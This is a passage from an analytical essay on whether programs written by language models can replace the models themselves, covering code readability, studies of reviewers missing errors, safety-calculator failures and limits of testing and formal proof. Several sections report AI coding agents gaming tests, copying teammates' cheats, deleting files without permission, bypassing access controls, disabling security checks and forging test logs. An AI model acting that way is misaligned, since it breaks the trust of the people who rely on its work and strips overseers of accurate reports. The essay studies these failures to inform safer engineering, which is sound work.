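Replacing the model with a program doesn't correct a wrong goal. If an insurer's policy denies a drug to patients who need it, a program that applies the policy perfectly will deny it to all of them. A bad rule, such as the mix-up over ibuprofen, also stays in the program unless someone notices it. The model still poses risks while it writes the program, when it may have access to the company's files and computers, and again whenever the company asks it for a new version.

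A commenter on Skalse's post raised this last problem, asking how anyone would check that the generator was safe. Skalse replied that in theory they wouldn't need to if they could verify its output independently. But Skalse conceded that in practice the generator would have to be reasonably well aligned, at least enough to write the code without hiding a backdoor that reviewers couldn't detect. Skalse expected this to be much easier than aligning an AI that acts in the world, because writing software is a short-term task that doesn't require lasting goals.

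That assumption was more natural in 2023 than it is now. Companies increasingly use models as agents that write software, working for long periods with access to real systems. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites reports of such models cheating on their tasks, taking destructive actions and bypassing system controls. A verified program may still be safe to run, but a company can have an accident before the program is finished.

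### Is there a readable program for every task?

Skalse also makes the more ambitious claim that if full interpretability is possible, readable programs exist for every important task. Interpretability researchers try to explain how neural networks produce their outputs. If they could fully explain a network that does the job of a chief executive, the explanation would describe a way of doing that job that people could understand and write as code.

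The reasoning holds if a full explanation is one detailed enough to run. "This part estimates how angry the customer is" explains something, but it isn't a program until somebody can state how the estimate works. Nobody knows whether explanations that complete are possible for large networks. Beren, a critic of the post, suspected that intelligence is too messy for such explanations, since all known examples come from brains and neural networks, not expert systems. Skalse replied that interpretability research would then fail too, which is a fair reply to someone counting on interpretability but gives no reason to expect either approach to succeed.

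Even if a readable program exists, someone has to find it. The seven-line formula that now ranks machines in Google's data centres was always possible, but Google's engineers didn't have it until AlphaEvolve's search produced it. Skalse accepts that a model might be able to do a task but not write a program for it, just as people can recognise a friend's face but can't write down how. *Learning Interpretable Code Explanations of LLM Behavior*, by students at Stanford, addresses a small version of the problem. They train one model to write programs that imitate another, and reward it for the share of test cases on which the program and the imitated model agree. As with the code world models, agreement on every test wouldn't rule out errors on other inputs.

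People also have to be able to read the program the generator finds. If the program for the chief executive's job had ten million lines, one person reading 200 lines an hour would need 50,000 hours to read it once. That is almost 30 years of full-time work, and the job would have changed by then.

Another commenter improved the argument by comparing the problem of explaining an existing network with that of writing a new program that performs about as well and comes with an explanation. Anyone who can solve the first problem can solve the second, because the explained network can serve as the program. The second may be much easier, since the generator is free to choose a clearer method. This seems right, and it is a good reason to try writing programs before trying to interpret networks. But writing such a program might still be far too hard, even if it is easier than interpreting a large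 language model.

Language models can write readable programs that make narrow medical predictions. *Medical Heuristic Learning* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model receives statistics from patient records along with medical background, such as sensible thresholds for each measurement. The model writes a set of rules in Python, then makes small edits in response to the rules' errors. The system keeps each valid version, so a reviewer can see how the rules developed. On several medical datasets, the researchers report accuracy comparable to the best conventional methods. They found that the rules did especially well when there were few patients or when very few of them had the condition.

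Alaswad, Aljaddouh and colleagues (2026) got worse results with a quicker method in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Rules for Heart Disease Prediction*. They prompted two models once each for a short list of rules, with no revisions. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rules were right for 80.3% of patients and GPT-4o's for 70.5%, while a random forest, which combines many decision trees, scored 90.2%. The two studies used different data, but the lack of revisions probably explains much of the difference. Both studies started from measurements already in a table, so neither tested whether a program can understand a patient's description of their symptoms.

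### Good rules that give bad advice together

A third commenter asked Skalse for an interesting, difficult task on which an expert system would be more robust than a small trained model, and doubted that there was one. The commenter argued that hard tasks have many edge cases, and that the expert system's rules would fail on them. Transparency would help people understand each failure afterwards, but it wouldn't prevent it.

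Skalse had no example, but replied that the main problem with old expert systems was the labour of building them. IBM's Watson, which answered quiz questions, took a large team four years to build. Many language models working together might do a thousand years' worth of work on a program in a weekend, and could write rules for far more edge cases than any human team.

Extra rules can also create new edge cases. Suppose the headache program gains two rules: patients on blood thinners should avoid ibuprofen and take paracetamol, and patients with serious liver disease should avoid paracetamol and take ibuprofen. A doctor reading either rule alone might well approve it. But when both rules apply to a patient, the program follows whichever comes first, and either drug could be dangerous. Twenty yes-or-no questions allow more than a million combinations of answers, and reading the rules one at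 a time doesn't show what the program recommends for each combination.

Skalse's discussion of rules that work only on average was a response to a related worry. The commenter who compared the two problems had pointed out that a strong chess program has to reward odd-looking features of a position because they tend to go with winning. Skalse saw no great difficulty in this, because people give each other such advice all the time. For instance, anyone can understand the advice that it often helps to solve a maze from the end, even without knowing why it works. By the same reasoning, a large collection of such rules is acceptable if each rule is intelligible. The painkiller example shows that this last step is wrong, because reviewers need to understand what the rules do together. The thousand years of cheap labour that would cover more edge cases would also produce far more code than anyone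 could review. Tools that check every combination automatically can help, but only if someone first states which combinations of patient and drug are unacceptable.

Skalse also accepted that competitive systems would probably need some parts that nobody can interpret, at least in some fields. One example is Stockfish, a chess program that uses a neural network to judge positions. This is harmless in chess, but in a medical program the uninterpretable part might be the one that decides whether a headache is serious.

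### What is a readable name worth?

Much of a program's readability comes from descriptive names. Calling a variable `is_faulty` instead of `x7` makes its meaning seem obvious, but John Wentworth argued in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022) that such names create an illusion of understanding.

Wentworth's example is a textbook diagram of cause and effect. The season affects both the rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of which can make the pavement wet, and a wet pavement is slippery. The mathematics doesn't use the labels that make this diagram look easy to understand. The same diagram could describe how the season affects bedroom temperature and exercise, which affect sleep, which affects the next day's work. If random strings replaced the labels, the model would behave exactly as before, but a reader would have no idea what it was about.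 For Wentworth, interpretability means finding out what a model's internal quantities correspond to in the world. This is just as hard for a node labelled "tree" as for an unlabelled neuron, and the label can make people think they already know the answer.

The refund program has this problem if its code sets `is_faulty` to true whenever an email contains "cracked", because the variable then depends on that word even when the kettle works. Neural networks can make a similar mistake when they learn reasoning shortcuts. But a reader of the program can trace `is_faulty` back through the code and see that it depends on a single word. Tracing a variable this way always ends at the program's inputs, so the reader then only has to check whether those inputs mean what people think they mean.

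One reply to Wentworth was that a smaller model can be easier to understand even if its parts are unlabelled. Suppose a symbolic model needs M such parts to solve a problem and a neural network needs N. If M is 5 and N is 5,000, the symbolic model is clearly easier to understand, because a person can study five parts one by one. If M is a trillion and N is a quadrillion, nobody will understand either. The reply works well for small programs such as the headache adviser, but it offers little reassurance about a program that could replace a chief executive, which would presumably be much closer to the second case.

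The heart disease rules of Alaswad and colleagues illustrate both sides. The paper defines 1 as heart disease and 0 as no heart disease. GPT-4o's rules return 0 for a large ST depression, a warning sign on a heart trace, if no earlier rule applies. For one group of patients, they also return 0 for chest pain brought on by exercise. Claude's rules return 0 for a very large ST depression. These rules make medical sense only if 0 means disease and 1 means healthy, so the labels in the data were probably reversed.

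The published scores also point to a mix-up. Recall is the share of positive cases that a method finds. The recall figures for the two sets of rules correspond to 30 and 20 out of 33 positive cases, while those for the other methods fit a total of 29, even though all the methods were supposed to be tested on the same 61 patients.

If the labels are reversed in both the rules and the test data, the two errors cancel out and the accuracy still looks respectable. Claude's rules would get 49 of the 61 patients right. A hospital that followed the paper and took 1 to mean disease would get only the other 12 right. Alaswad and colleagues write that the rules "align with medical intuition", but add that they didn't formally evaluate clinical validity. The names `oldpeak` (the ST depression) and `exang` (the chest pain) are accurate, but the label on the outcome is misleading.

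GPT-4o's list is also misleading in a smaller way. Its first rule checks whether the patient's maximum heart rate is above 150, which suggests that heart rate matters. But the second rule repeats the first without that condition and returns the same answer, so heart rate never affects the result.

Still, anyone who knows a little cardiology can find the reversal, provided they read about ten lines of the program. A random forest trained on the same reversed labels would make the same mistake, but it would have no single line where a doctor was likely to notice it.

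### How well do people understand generated code?

Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, tested how well 35 students, academics and professional developers could find errors in code without running it. Each participant wrote one short Java program alone and another with a chatbot's help, and read only the description of a third task. The researchers then planted four errors in each of the participant's two programs and five in a ready-made program for the third task.

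| Program | Errors found | Average time | Share of reported errors that weren't errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written alone | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s | 2.4% |
| Written with the chatbot | 80.0% | 2 min 33 s | 3.4% |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s | 12.7% |

The last row matches the position of an independent reviewer of a generated program, and participants in that position missed a third of the errors. If a reviewer had a 66.9% chance of finding each error, independently of the others, they would find all five only 13% of the time. Real reviewers might do worse, since most real programs are far longer than the single methods tested here, and the participants knew there were errors to find. But many participants were students, and real reviewers can run the code and use testing tools.

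The middle row suggests that people understand a program better if they helped to produce it. But they are also less independent and may share whatever misunderstanding led to an error. Working with the chatbot also didn't guarantee that participants paid much attention. Ten admitted to checking the generated code only superficially, and one described the approach as "tests pass, zap, done".

Some researchers propose that people review something shorter than the program, such as assertions, which are statements that must be true of the program's output. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) asked 86 programmers to judge whether assertions that language models had written for short Python functions were correct. The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, about the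 same as guessing. They were equally confident in both cases, and more experienced programmers did no better.

In one example, a function takes two lists and returns the items they share, without repeats. The incorrect assertion goes wrong when an item appears twice in the first list. Given [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], it rejects the correct answer, [1]. Only 10% of the participants who saw this assertion spotted the mistake.

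Such a review achieves little, by a rough calculation. Suppose a model writes 100 assertions, of which 90 are correct. Reviewers with these success rates would approve about 67 of the correct assertions and 5 of the incorrect ones. The share of incorrect assertions would fall from 10% of those written to 7% of those approved, and the reviewers would have rejected 23 correct ones. The assertions in the study came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Current models make fewer mistakes, but the remaining mistakes may be harder to spot, so reviewers aren't necessarily more useful now.

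Kaufman and colleagues also tested whether explanatory comments help, since models routinely add them to their code. Overall they didn't, even when they were accurate. Participants did worse with comments that left out part of what the assertion required, judging 54% of these cases correctly against 63% with no comment, yet they felt more confident. This result fits Wentworth's worry that a plausible description in English can make people feel that they understand code without helping them understand it.

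Telling reviewers to be careful with generated code may not be enough. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto et al., 2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed code. People had written all of it, but labels attributed some parts to a language model. Participants looked at those parts for longer, up to 60% longer when the code was complex, but their eyes moved over them in much the same way as over the rest, which suggests they weren't reading more thoroughly. The study didn't measure how many faults they found, so the extra time may have helped a little.

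In all these experiments, a person at least read the code. On GitHub, programmers submit changes to software as pull requests, which others can review before accepting them. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests in their data received no review, and that AI agents did most of the reviewing that took place. The people in charge of critical medical software are presumably more careful, but the findings show that when code is easy to generate and nobody insists on review, people often don't review it.

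AI companies have the same difficulty, despite employing some of the best programmers. Bodkin and colleagues report that AI writes at least three-quarters of the new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, as saying "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They also found that leading open-source AI projects were producing more code while human reviewers made fewer comments per line. They cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026) in which developers who learned a new programming library with AI help were worse at reading and debugging code that used it.

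Their remedy is a comprehension audit, which resembles the oral examination of a doctoral thesis. Independent auditors choose a piece of work and question the people responsible for it, who must explain, without help from an AI, the design and how the code behaves. If they can't, the company must stop releasing anything that depends on the work until they can. Auditors wouldn't have to examine every project. If a quarter of them would fail, 17 random audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one, though the same chance would take 90 audits if only 5% would fail.

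Nobody has yet shown that such audits reduce errors, but auditing a single fixed program would at least take little effort. For example, before a hospital deployed the heart disease rules, an auditor could ask the doctor responsible what the program returns for a patient with a large ST depression, and why.

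## What goes wrong in programs written by language models?

Reviewers miss many errors in code they didn't write, so it helps to know which errors to expect. The more dangerous errors are those that don't crash the program, because a crash gets noticed. A program with such an error may calculate the wrong thing, behave differently from the code it replaces, let an attacker in, or work only on the tests it was written to pass.

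### A calculator that halves the safety margin

US safety rules require a scaffold to hold at least four times its intended load, so a scaffold that can hold 4,000 pounds has a limit of 1,000. A calculator that divides by two instead of four would approve 2,000 pounds, and nothing on the screen would look wrong.

*Is Vibe Coding the Future?* (Uddin, 2026) gives this as an example of faulty safety logic and measures how often such errors occur. Vibe coding means describing software to a language model in ordinary words and using the code without reading it. The study simulates people on building sites making their own safety calculators this way.

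Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, wrote 150 requests, 50 for each of three types of user. Safety managers cite the regulations and supply the numbers. Foremen are rushed and informal but give most of the context. Workers leave out important facts, such as the length of a safety line. Uddin sent every request once to each of three small, cheap models and collected 450 Python scripts.

Each script ran in a sandbox for up to five seconds. Gemini 3.1 Pro then read the code, the output and the regulations, and judged whether the calculation was correct. A script counted as a silent failure if it ran without an error but got the safety rules wrong. In this table, the last column follows from the study's counts:

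| Model | Scripts that ran (of 150) | Silent failures | Share of running scripts | Share of all scripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 102 | 36 | 35.3% | 24.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 140 | 58 | 41.4% | 38.7% |
| GPT-4o-Mini | 142 | 80 | 56.3% | 53.3% |
| All three | 384 | 174 | 45.3% | 38.7% |

Uddin attributes Claude 3.5 Haiku's low rate largely to how often its scripts crashed. Still, a crash is better than a wrong number for someone about to climb a scaffold. GPT-4o-Mini's scripts hardly ever crashed, but more than half of them gave users a wrong answer with no warning. Only 16% of the 450 scripts included any error-handling code, and 32% did not state clearly whether the situation was safe.

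Uddin reports that the scripts invented missing data for 64.7% of the safety managers' requests, 82.0% of the foremen's and 87.3% of the workers'. For example, if a user asks about a trench without giving the soil type, a script might assume "Type A", the most stable kind, which allows the steepest walls. Uddin breaks down only this rate by type of user, not the rate of silent failures.

These figures are hard to interpret because Uddin's instructions required the models to fill in realistic values for anything missing and forbade scripts that ask the user questions. A model could therefore be counted as inventing data for following the instructions. The models could still have printed a warning, but the percentages probably reflect compliance with these instructions more than carelessness.

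### How much does the 45% show?

The silent failure rate has weaknesses too. The three models were old by 2026, and a current model would probably do much better. Gemini 3.1 Pro both wrote the requests and graded the results. Two people also graded 90 of the scripts and agreed closely with Gemini's grades, but they were software developers, and all three graders could easily have missed an error about trench regulations. There was also no comparison with site managers' own spreadsheets and mental arithmetic, which go wrong as well.

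Nobody tested or revised the scripts before grading, either. A process like Compiled AI's, which compares a program's outputs with known answers, should catch a scaffold calculator that divides by two. The study therefore provides little evidence about how often carefully checked programs fail. But only 55% of the scripts that ran got the rules right, so running without errors is very weak evidence that a program is correct.

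Making such a script deterministic doesn't help, because it would approve the same overloaded scaffold every time. Uddin recommends fixed code with a bounded model call, where experts would check each safety formula once and a language model would only interpret what the user types. A model could still draft the formulas, as long as an expert checked them before anyone relied on them.

### Losing meaning in translation

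There is also room for misunderstanding when a language model translates an old program into another programming language, even though the old code already determines what the new code should do. *Can chatbots craft correct code?*, a blog post from the security company Trail of Bits, gives a small example. Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 were each asked to translate a C function that adds 1 to a whole number into Python, and all three returned a function that also adds 1.

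An ordinary whole number in C usually has a maximum of 2,147,483,647. Adding 1 to that causes integer overflow. The C language doesn't define the result, so the number might become a large negative one, or the program might crash. Python has no such limit and returns 2,147,483,648.

It seems harsh to call this a mistake. The Python function gives the right answer wherever C defines one, and most human programmers would probably have written it the same way. The post's stronger point is that nobody can tell from the function alone whether the difference matters. A careful translator would have to ask whether any other part of the old system relied on a counter jumping back after reaching its maximum, because the new version would break that part.

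Translating in the other direction is riskier. Suppose the shop adds up its refunds in pence with a Python program, and a model translates it into C using C's ordinary integer type. The new program works until the total passes £21,474,836.47, after which it may report a negative total. A test that refunds a few hundred kettles would miss the error because its total would be too small.

The post also describes a repair that changed what a program did. Vendetect, a tool that detects copied code, had crashed on a developer's computer. Claude blamed a function that calls itself and rewrote it as a loop. This stopped the crash, but the tool no longer produced any output. The cause was two files whose names differed only in capitalization, which the developer's computer couldn't tell apart. The new failure was less obvious than the crash, although the existing tests caught it.

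Compilers, which turn source code into instructions for a processor, also translate programs, but their designers build them to preserve meaning and treat any unintended change as a bug. A language model comes with no guarantee that the code it writes preserves meaning, and running the finished code without the model doesn't add one.

It is hard to say how common these errors are. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, examined 547 safety failures that users of AI coding tools had reported on GitHub, and none was a mistranslation between programming languages. Such errors may be rare, but users also can't report ones they haven't noticed.

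### Security flaws

In one of those 547 incidents, an agent presented code as ready for use although it contained 16 serious SQL injection flaws. SQL is a language for querying databases. If the refund program asks for an order number and pastes whatever the customer types into an SQL query, a customer could type SQL instead and change the query so that it returns everybody's orders. A safe program sends the typed text separately from the query, so that the database treats it only as data.

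Both versions find the right order for an honest customer, so both pass a test that checks only normal answers. The flaw also removes one of the main advantages of a fixed program, which is that customers can't give it instructions through the text they enter.

Al Hasan and Biswas count 41 incidents of insecure coding and 44 in which passwords or other secrets leaked. These numbers don't show what share of generated programs are insecure, because nobody knows how many programs people generated without reporting a problem. They also can't show whether newer models write safer code, which researchers can find out only by giving old and new models the same tasks and running the same security tests on the results.

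A narrower problem, which has been measured better, is that models sometimes write code that loads a package (a ready-made collection of code) that doesn't exist. Al Hasan and Biswas cite a study by Spracklen and colleagues, who found more than 205,000 different invented package names in 576,000 code samples from 16 models. Normally the program fails to load the package, but an attacker can publish a harmful package under an invented name and wait for someone to install it. Only one of the 547 incidents involved an invented package, perhaps because coding agents now run their code and see the error.

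The evidence comparing models with human programmers is also limited. Uddin cites a 2025 analysis by CodeRabbit that found 1.7 times as many issues in code written with AI as in code written by people, including more security flaws. CodeRabbit sells a code review tool, so it benefits from such findings. People may also use AI for different kinds of work than they do by hand, so a fair comparison would give people and models the same tasks. The Trail of Bits author thinks models' error rates are "not even close" to being as low as humans', but gives no figures.

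Some security flaws are fairly easy to prevent. Scanning tools can find many queries built by pasting text together, and Compiled AI runs them before release. The Trail of Bits author suggests having models assemble tested modules instead of writing sensitive parts, such as a login system, from scratch. Other flaws are specific to the business. If the refund program never checks that the order belongs to the person asking, a scanner may not flag any line. A generator with bad aims could also hide a flaw deliberately, which might be even harder for reviewers to spot than an accidental one.

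### Passing the test by luck

A search that tries many programs and keeps the best may pick one that scored well by chance. Suppose the shop scores refund programs on 50 old emails, and the generator writes 200 programs, each of which would be right on 80% of all emails. On average, a program gets 40 of the 50 right, but if the programs' errors are independent, there is about a 68% chance that at least one gets 47 or more. The shop would then deploy that program expecting it to be right on at least 94% of emails, when its true accuracy is 80%.

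This is called overfitting. The effect is usually smaller than this in a real search, because the programs descend from one another and make similar mistakes. But the generator often receives the emails that a program got wrong, and can add a rule for each one. In the extreme case, the program contains a list of the test emails and their correct answers.

Testing the winner on emails that the search never used reveals both problems. Google tested AlphaEvolve's scheduling formula the same way, on data its search hadn't used. But if the shop keeps running searches until a winner also does well on the new emails, it will eventually overfit to them too.

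Fresh emails don't help if the scorer is faulty. Suppose it counts only the cases the program decides, not those it passes to staff. A program that decides one very easy kind of case and passes on the rest would score 100% on any set of emails. To catch this, the shop has to read the program or notice that its staff are as busy as before.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines reward hacking as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. A coding agent has more ways to do this than a program in a simple search, because it can often open or change the files that contain the tests. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents programming problems that they could pass by copying the expected answers into their code or editing the test files. Another language model that read the agents' work was very good at detecting clear cases of cheating, and extra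 hidden tests did little to improve detection.

### How often do models cheat?

The security company Gray Swan began publishing a comparison in December 2026. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports further results from the same test. These are nine of the 20 models:

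| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Newer models from the same company tend to cheat less. Claude Opus 5.5 cheats less than a third as often as Claude Opus 5, and all the Gemini 4 models that Faisal mentions cheat far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash. The figures are uncertain, and the range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan also sells private tests to AI companies, although it pays for the public ones itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy.

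The rates also depend heavily on the task. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, which tested 13 models, rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for a version of DeepSeek-R1. But MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that METR, which evaluates AI models, found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of a test called MirrorCode. A company therefore can't assume that a model's rate on one of these tests applies to writing refund programs.

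Only some kinds of cheating affect the finished program. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was using. That does damage immediately but leaves no defect in any code. If an agent writes "if the order number is 1042, approve" because order 1042 is in the tests, the line stays in the program after the model is no longer used, until someone removes it. No new ways of cheating can appear in the program once it is in service, and a reviewer would probably find the existing line suspicious and could remove it.

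### Cheating that spreads

Several agents often work on a program together, or one model revises another's code. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied what happens when one agent cheats, in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each programming problem had one faulty test, which correct code failed. Agents could pass only by writing code to fit the faulty test, which their instructions forbade. An honest agent could still submit the correct code or report the test.

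When agents running GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid also put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's code. Code that passed the tests was marked "accepted" in the record. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% cheated. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Once a teammate's accepted cheat appeared in the record, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

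An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw them in the record still cheated. Agents can still learn from a rejected cheat how to pass the test. Warnings from honest agents worked better than rejecting cheats. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

Claude Opus 5.5 didn't cheat, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking may depend on the set-up. Cheating also didn't always carry over to new work. In networks of 256 agents, it spread from neighbour to neighbour on the first problem, but none of the 3,055 agents that went on to a second problem cheated on it.

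These results are worrying for searches like AlphaEvolve's, which show the model earlier programs and their scores. A high score is much like the label "accepted". If a program exploits a flaw in the scorer, the search will tend to keep it and show it to the model as an example to build on. Vaid didn't test such a search, and AlphaEvolve needn't have a rule against exploiting the scorer, so the rates wouldn't apply there. But engineers who find a program that exploits the scorer should probably delete it and its descendants from the database and fix the scorer, instead of just giving the program a low score.

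Every task in Vaid's study had a faulty test, and the experimenters planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The study therefore doesn't show how often cheating occurs when the tests are sound, or how many cheats would pass review and reach customers. It does suggest that one faulty test can affect far more than one program.

### Damage during the build

Some failures harm the company before there is a program to deploy. Al Hasan and Biswas started with 16,586 reports about 13 AI models and coding tools, including Claude Code. Language models narrowed these down to 789, and people confirmed 547 as real safety failures. None of these users was trying to make the tool misbehave. The researchers rated 326 of the failures as high or critical in severity, and one failure could belong to several categories. These were the most common:

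| Type of failure | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Breaking an explicit instruction | 221 |
| Deleting code, data or files without permission | 134 |
| Getting around access controls | 100 |
| Forgetting earlier instructions or the state of the project | 89 |
| Claiming without evidence to have done something | 86 |
| Forging evidence, such as a test log | 53 |

In one incident, an agent deleted 3,421 lines of working code, the product of 23 days' work. In another, a developer asked for a small database and got one meant for large companies. The developer found out six months later from a $2,400 bill that should have been about $30. More than 65% of the incidents happened while agents were fixing bugs or setting up and configuring systems.

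People were annoyed enough to report these incidents, so the incidents are probably more severe than typical failures. They also can't show how often agents fail. Human programmers delete the wrong files too, and the study has no comparable set of human accidents.

Deploying a fixed program doesn't remove this risk, but engineers can limit it by having the generator work on a copy of the code, without access to live data or the ability to spend money. They should also run the final tests themselves, since an agent that reports success may not have run them. In one incident, an agent got past failing tests by disabling some of the program's security checks. If nobody had noticed, the company could have released a program that passed every test but lacked those checks.

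## What can tests and proofs establish before release?

When a program passes its tests, engineers can estimate an upper limit on how often it will fail, but they could estimate the same limit for a language model that passed the same tests. A program can also come with a proof that covers every input, though only for properties that somebody has written down.

### What 3,000 passes show

Suppose the shop picks 3,000 emails at random from those its customers send, staff work out the right decision for each, and the refund program gets them all right. If the program fails on a share p of all emails, the chance that it passes n tests in a row is

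(1 − p)^n

A program that fails on 0.1% of emails has a 0.999^3,000 chance, or just under 5%, of passing 3,000 tests without a failure, and a program with a higher failure rate has a smaller chance. If the shop's program passes all 3,000, the shop can therefore be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 0.1%. When no test fails, this limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests. To show with the same confidence that the program fails less than once in a million emails, the shop would need about three million tests without a failure, and staff would have to know the right answer to each.

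This calculation doesn't depend on how the system works, so it applies equally to a language model. The one difference is that a deterministic program that has handled an email correctly will always handle that same email correctly, while a model might fail on a second attempt. This matters little here, because customers rarely send the same email twice. If a shop trusts its program only because it passed many tests, it has no more reason to trust the program than a language model that passed the same tests.

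The limit also holds only if the emails in service are like the ones in the tests. Suppose the program gets every email about a gift wrong. In spring, when the shop collects its tests, 1 email in 2,000 is about a gift, so the program has a 22% chance of passing all 3,000 tests. If 1 email in 10 is about a gift after Christmas, the program will fail on 10% of emails, a hundred times the limit.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without its test driver intervening, and concludes that the car probably fails less than once per million miles. By the formula above, we can be only 63% confident of that. At 95% confidence, the upper limit is three failures per million miles. The paper adds that the result may stop holding if other drivers get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them.

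Tests before release are weaker evidence of safety when attackers will search for inputs that make the system fail. Dalrymple and colleagues note that users found ways around ChatGPT's safety measures within a day of its release, although evaluators had studied it for months.

The shop could try to get a lower limit on the failure rate by running two programs on each email and asking staff to decide when they disagree. If each program fails at most once in 1,000 emails, and their failures are independent, both fail on the same email at most once in a million emails. But two programs that the same model wrote from the same instructions probably share many mistakes.

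### What engineers can check in code

Static analysis tools, such as Compiled AI's security scanners, examine code without running it, so they can find general mistakes on paths that no test reaches.

Coverage tools record which parts of the code ran during testing. If none of the test emails was about a gift, the report will show that the lines for gifts never ran, and engineers can write a test for them. A similar report on a language model would be of little use, because the model runs much the same calculations for almost any email. Full coverage is still fairly weak evidence that the code is correct, since a single test can run every line of a scaffold calculator even if it divides by two when it should divide by four.

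Formal verification can cover inputs that nobody has tried. Suppose a patient needs 15 mg of a drug per kilogram of body weight, but more than 1,000 mg is dangerous. A dose calculator has three steps:

1. Multiply the patient's weight in kilograms by 15.
2. If the result is more than 1,000, replace it with 1,000.
3. Return the result.

The specification is that the result never exceeds 1,000. The proof has two cases. If the number after step 1 is more than 1,000, step 2 replaces it with 1,000. Otherwise, step 2 leaves it unchanged, at 1,000 or less. Every number falls into one of these cases, so the program meets the specification for every weight.

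Testing could establish the same result for this program, because there are only about 3,000 weights between 0 and 300 kg in steps of 0.1 kg, and a computer could try them all in a moment. But if the formula also used the patient's age in years and two blood-test results with 1,000 possible values each, there would be about 300 billion combinations to test. The proof would still have two cases, as long as the program still ended with steps 2 and 3.

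Even this proof has a gap. Most computers store decimals in a format that includes a value called NaN, for "not a number", which results from calculations such as 0 divided by 0. Any test of whether NaN is more or less than something comes out false. If the weight is NaN, the test in step 2 for a result above 1,000 is therefore false, and the program returns NaN unchanged, even though NaN isn't at most 1,000 either. A verification tool that models the computer's arithmetic exactly would detect this case, but one that treats all values as ordinary numbers would accept the program.

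Tools can also prove properties of small neural networks. Guo and colleagues give the example of an aircraft collision-avoidance system that must always order a turn when another aircraft comes within a set distance. But these methods don't scale to large language models.

### A useless program can meet its specification

A program that always returns 0 also never exceeds 1,000 mg. It meets the specification perfectly and treats nobody.

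*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The programmer writes an "ensures" clause stating what a function must achieve, and Dafny tries to prove that the code achieves it. The example function should return the largest number in a list, but its clause only requires the result to be zero or more. Dafny therefore accepts code that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7.

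They also measured how much verification proves in practice. They reproduced a published system in which a language model, here Claude Opus 4.7, writes programs in Dafny and software translates them into Python. On a set of short programming problems, Dafny accepted 99.1% of 1,640 programs. But 94.7% of the accepted programs had no ensures clause, which states what must be true of a program's result. Dafny had proved that these programs would finish and wouldn't, for example, read past the end of a list, but nothing general about their answers. Only 1.9% had a clause that referred to a separately written specification.

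This finding shows that the 99.1% figure doesn't measure correctness, though it sounds as if it does. The other programs may still be correct, since a clause can state a requirement properly without referring to anything else. The original system checked its answers by running examples.

Vempaty and colleagues built another system that requires every program to refer to a specification, which a language model also writes. Of the programs that met this requirement and passed the verifier, 11.5% on one benchmark and 14.8% on another still failed hidden tests. Most of these failures probably came from specifications that allowed wrong answers, although faults in the translation or the tests could explain some.

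Engineers can reduce this problem by testing whether the specification rejects answers they know to be wrong. For example, the rule "at most 1,000 mg" accepts a dose of 0 mg for a 20 kg child, so it needs another condition. This may work better than asking people to read specifications, since programmers in the study by Kaufman and colleagues recognised only about half of the incorrect assertions.

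The hospital could require the result to be exactly 15 times the weight, up to a limit of 1,000. That rules out the useless program, but the specification then repeats the program's formula, so if 15 is the wrong number, it is wrong in both. The specification also depends on the weight being in kilograms. If a nurse enters a 20 kg child's weight in pounds, as 44, the program returns 660 mg instead of 300, more than twice the right dose, even though the proof is still valid.

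Some important properties, such as running time, don't concern the output. Trail of Bits points out that cryptographic code has to take the same time on every input, because an attacker can use differences in timing to work out a password. Most programming languages have no way to state this requirement, and a proof that the answers are right doesn't establish it.

### Checking a proof without trusting its producer

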